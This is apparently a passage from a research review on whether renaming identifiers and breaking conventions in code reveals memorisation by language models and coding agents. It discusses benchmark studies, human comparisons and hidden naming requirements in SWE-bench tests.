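|---|---|---|
| Neutral placeholders | 3.7 | 7.0 |
| Visually confusable strings | 9.3 | 14.1 |
| Terms from another field | 1.8 | 9.4 |
| Misleading names | 4.0 | 3.2 |

Le, Pham and colleagues suggest that models use familiar names to retrieve memorised answers and that renaming prevents this, but that can't be the whole explanation. All four kinds of renaming remove the original names, so if lost recall were the only cause, the four drops should be about equal. Confusable strings caused far larger drops than the others, presumably because the models mixed up the variables. DeepSeek V3, for instance, lost 20.7 points on the classes with confusable strings and 0.2 with terms from another field.

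By the same reasoning, lost memory can explain at most the smallest drop in each column, 1.8 points for the classes and 3.2 for the contest code. This assumes that every kind of renaming replaced the same names and that none of the new names helped the models. The limit is also rough, since one class out of 37 is worth 2.7 points.

Nobody seems to have made this comparison with agents in whole repositories, though it would need no new tasks. Researchers could run an agent on three copies of a repository, with the names replaced by close synonyms in one, neutral placeholders in another and terms from another field in the third. If the agent's score fell as much with synonyms, which keep most of the meaning, as with placeholders, then the loss of evidence from names would be an unlikely cause of the drop.

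### People and models on the same code

*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, June 2026) compared models with people directly. The human results came from an earlier study in which 50 computer science students predicted the output of Python and JavaScript functions under 15 lines long. Each of the 20 functions came in five versions. Two had new names, one had its steps cut into blocks that a dispatcher runs in order, and one combined this restructuring with renaming. Seven small models, each with at most eight billion parameters, did the same tasks.

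The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the students and for the two strongest models.

| | Original | Meaningless names | Misleading names | Restructured | Restructured and renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 40.5 | 38.7 | 38.0 | 34.2 | 31.1 |
| Most experienced students | 40.5 | 44.0 | 55.6 | 40.0 | 37.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8 | 64.2 | 51.8 | 57.0 | 56.2 |
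| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0 | 44.0 | 34.2 | 37.6 | 33.0 |

Meaningless names made little difference to the students or to these two models. The functions came from HumanEval-X, a public benchmark, so the models may well have seen them in training. If the models had depended on the names to recall something useful, their scores should have fallen when the names were meaningless.

With misleading names, the students as a whole lost about 2 points and the models lost 11 to 12. The most experienced students did better, which Le, Nguyen and Nguyen take as a sign that experts rely on structure more than on names. No model showed the same improvement. But the experienced students' percentages appear to correspond to 17 correct answers out of 42 on the original code and 15 out of 27 with misleading names, and a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

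Whether people and models find the same code hard depends on the model. Across the functions and their versions, the students' accuracy had correlations of 0.30 to 0.47 with that of the four models trained to reason step by step, and 0.02 to 0.10 with that of the other three. These correlations mostly reflect which functions are hard, and are weaker evidence of whether a given renaming hurts students and models alike. Phi-4 Mini had the highest correlation but answered only 3–6% of the questions correctly.

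A stronger model may be harder to mislead. Guzmán Lorenzo (2026), in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 a physics simulation with misleading names, such as `attraction` for the repelling force. When the code was readable, the model corrected the wrong names. When the code was heavily scrambled, it kept them in its reconstruction, usually next to comments that described the operation correctly. The study covers only two programs, and the author was the only person who scored the comments. An agent in an altered repository reads unscrambled code, so the result for readable code is more relevant here.

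All of these experiments give the reader the relevant code. In a repository of 3,000 files, names also help the reader find it. A model that can follow a function full of placeholder names might still fail to find that function, and a test of output prediction can't detect this failure.

### Unfamiliar conventions

Conventions also give readers evidence about code. In Python, a leading underscore marks a function as internal, and capital letters mark a constant. Programmers expect a simple `for` loop where code visits every item in a list. When a tool turns that loop into a `while` loop that fetches each item explicitly, a reader has to work out whether the author had a reason for it.

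Knowing common naming and coding conventions is part of general programming skill. This knowledge helps less when code breaks those conventions, so an agent with no memory of a repository can still do worse after an unconventional rewrite. A company whose own code follows ordinary conventions has no reason to rate the agent lower for this.

*NovelAPIBench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a model's failures can depend on unfamiliarity. It contains 1,670 small tasks built around functions that Python libraries had added or changed since December 2023, all of which the model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had failed three times without help. The model solved 67.2% of them when given examples of how to use the function, 50.0% when given only its source code, and 3.2% when given only a description of its behaviour. A few of these successes are probably luck, since a model that has failed three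 times may succeed on the fourth attempt. Still, on most of the tasks the model had lacked information that it could use once it was provided.

An agent that sees `LedgerSuite` for the first time is in a similar position, except that it can look up the repository's many examples of other code calling the class. Unfamiliarity would then make the agent's runs longer, and the agent would fail mainly when it ran out of steps or gave up early.

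### When memory overrides the page

An agent can also fail because of what it remembers, for example when it knows an old version of a library so well that it ignores the documentation it was given. This is much closer to what people mean when they say that a model recites instead of reasoning.

Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) deliberately set up this conflict in *When LLMs Lag Behind*. They collected 270 changes made after December 2023 to functions in popular Python libraries, and chose 11 models whose training data ended before then. They gave each model a description of a change and asked it to write a short program that used the new version. For example, they told models that `scipy.histogram` no longer exists and that programmers should call `numpy.histogram` directly.

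With only the description, 74.6% of the programs made at least some use of the change. With the full documentation as well, 92.9% did. Among the programs that used the change, the share that ran without an error rose from 42.6% to 66.4%. Functions whose parameters had changed caused the most trouble. Ashik and colleagues think this is because the new version closely resembles the one the models have memorised.

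The clearest cases of models relying on memory despite the change were rare. In the best setup, where the models also reasoned step by step and checked their own work, 195 programs did not reflect the change. Only 16.4% of those used the old function alone, which is about 32 programs, or roughly 1% of the 2,970. More often, the model left out what the description asked for or used a function that didn't exist. Memory of the old function may have contributed to some of those failures too, but we can't tell from the failures themselves.

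### What an old name reveals

An agent may fail a task because it misreads the code, runs out of steps or loses a useful clue, none of which requires memory of the original repository. It is much harder to explain without such memory why an agent would write `QuerySet` in a repository where every visible copy of that name has been changed to `LedgerSuite`, since training is the obvious source of the name.

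An agent's use of an old name is strongest as evidence of memorisation when the name is distinctive and the agent couldn't have read it anywhere in the task. A programmer might independently call a function `get_name`, but is unlikely to come up with `get_best_parsable_locale`. In Ashik and colleagues' experiment, the description mentioned the old function, so even a model with no memory of `scipy.histogram` could have copied the name from the prompt. The file-naming test by Liang and colleagues has a similar weakness when an issue hints at the path.

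Models can use remembered answers as well as names. In another experiment, Le, Pham and colleagues gave models new inputs for the ClassEval and LiveCodeBench programs, chosen so that the correct output differed from the one in the dataset. They counted how often a model gave the dataset's output anyway. On LiveCodeBench, Llama 4 Maverick did this 9 times with the original names, 5 times with confusable strings and 3 times with misleading names. DeepSeek V3 never did. A model is very unlikely to reach the dataset's output by following the code, so Llama's results suggest that the original names helped trigger memories and that the model still recalled some outputs after the renaming.

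Researchers could search the agents' commands, reasoning and patches from existing runs for old names. This might also reveal a leak in SchrodingerRepo, because the original files are still on disk. If an agent remembers `QuerySet` and searches for it, the translator would probably pass the word on unchanged, and the search would succeed. The agent would then have used its memory on the altered copy, so the drop in score would understate how much memory helps it.

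A run without any old names doesn't clear the agent, however, because it may have written a remembered fix with the new names.

### Names that only the tests contain

Some tasks can't be solved by reasoning alone, because the hidden tests use a name that the issue never mentions. Ganhotra calls this a hidden naming contract. An agent can write a function that does everything the user asked for and still fail because the tests call it by another name.

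Memory helps directly here, as it did when GPT-5.2 recalled Django's `edit_only` parameter. In the excerpt of its reasoning that OpenAI published, the model goes on to mention the hidden tests, so it seems to have considered them when it added the parameter.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026) estimated how many tasks have tests that demand unstated details of any kind in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol read each task's description and tests, and a task counted only if both models judged that some reasonable, correct fix would fail the tests. On tasks that earlier evidence had classified as fair or unfair, this method caught 89% of the unfair ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones.

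It flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro (35%). The 30 best submissions on Verified solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. When Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the tests for the flagged tasks, 61% of 2,186 rejected patches passed. Some of those patches may still be wrong, because 29% of rejected patches also passed when tests were deliberately loosened for tasks that neither judge had flagged.

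Besides missing names, these faults include tests that require the exact wording of an error message or an arbitrary return value such as `"0-0-0"`. Dan and colleagues likewise put names, files and behaviour into a single category when they audited SWE-bench Pro.

*Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) studies names separately. SWE-bench Pro normally gives agents a list of requirements and the interface of the new code. The researchers removed both, then restored only selected facts about the new names that the code and the tests share. The table shows how many of 68 tasks each model solved, with one run per task.

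| Model | No names | Names only | Names, file locations and parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 38 | 37 | 50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7 | 15 | 20 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 2 | 7 | 10 |

All three models did better with the full details. GPT 5.6 Luna gained nothing from the names alone, and it solved 38 tasks without them. It may have remembered or guessed those names. A model rated how hard each name was to recover, giving an average of 1.88 on a scale where 2 means convention narrows the choice and 3 means the developers chose freely. Some names would be very hard to guess. For example, one Ansible task requires a new function called `get_best_parsable_locale` in a new file called `locale.py`.

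### How renaming changes the guess

Renaming can remove the clues a programmer needs to guess the name a hidden test expects. Suppose a user of the invented date project asks for a function for times like the existing one for dates, and the hidden test calls the new function `parse_time`. In the original repository, a programmer who sees `parse_date` would very likely choose `parse_time`. In the renamed copy, the existing function is `load_mark`, so she might choose `load_time`, and the test would fail.

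| How the agent chooses the name | Original | Renamed copy |
|---|---|---|
| It remembers `parse_time` from training | Passes | Passes |
| It follows the project's naming pattern | Passes | Fails |
| It picks a name of its own | Fails | Fails |

On a task like this, an agent that reasoned from the code fails once the repository is altered, while an agent that remembered the answer still passes. The usual inference, that failure after the alteration indicates memorisation, would therefore misclassify both agents.

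Tools differ in how they treat names that first appear in the fix. CodeCocoon changes names in the hidden tests using a list it made before the fix existed, so a name introduced by the fix would keep its original form. SchrodingerRepo runs the tests on the original names. Its translator might turn `load_time` back into `parse_time` if it handles each word separately, but not if it recognises only whole names it has already shown to the agent.

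The effect could be large enough to matter. Aggarwal and Hu gave 39 of the Verified tasks their most severe rating, which covers new names that the description never mentions, along with private methods and other internal details. Those tasks account for 7.8 percentage points of the score, slightly more than agents lost from renaming alone. The real effect must be much smaller, because names account for only some of the 39 and agents fail many of them in both versions. Researchers could measure it by stating the required names in both versions of each issue, or by leaving out the flagged tasks and recalculating the drop.
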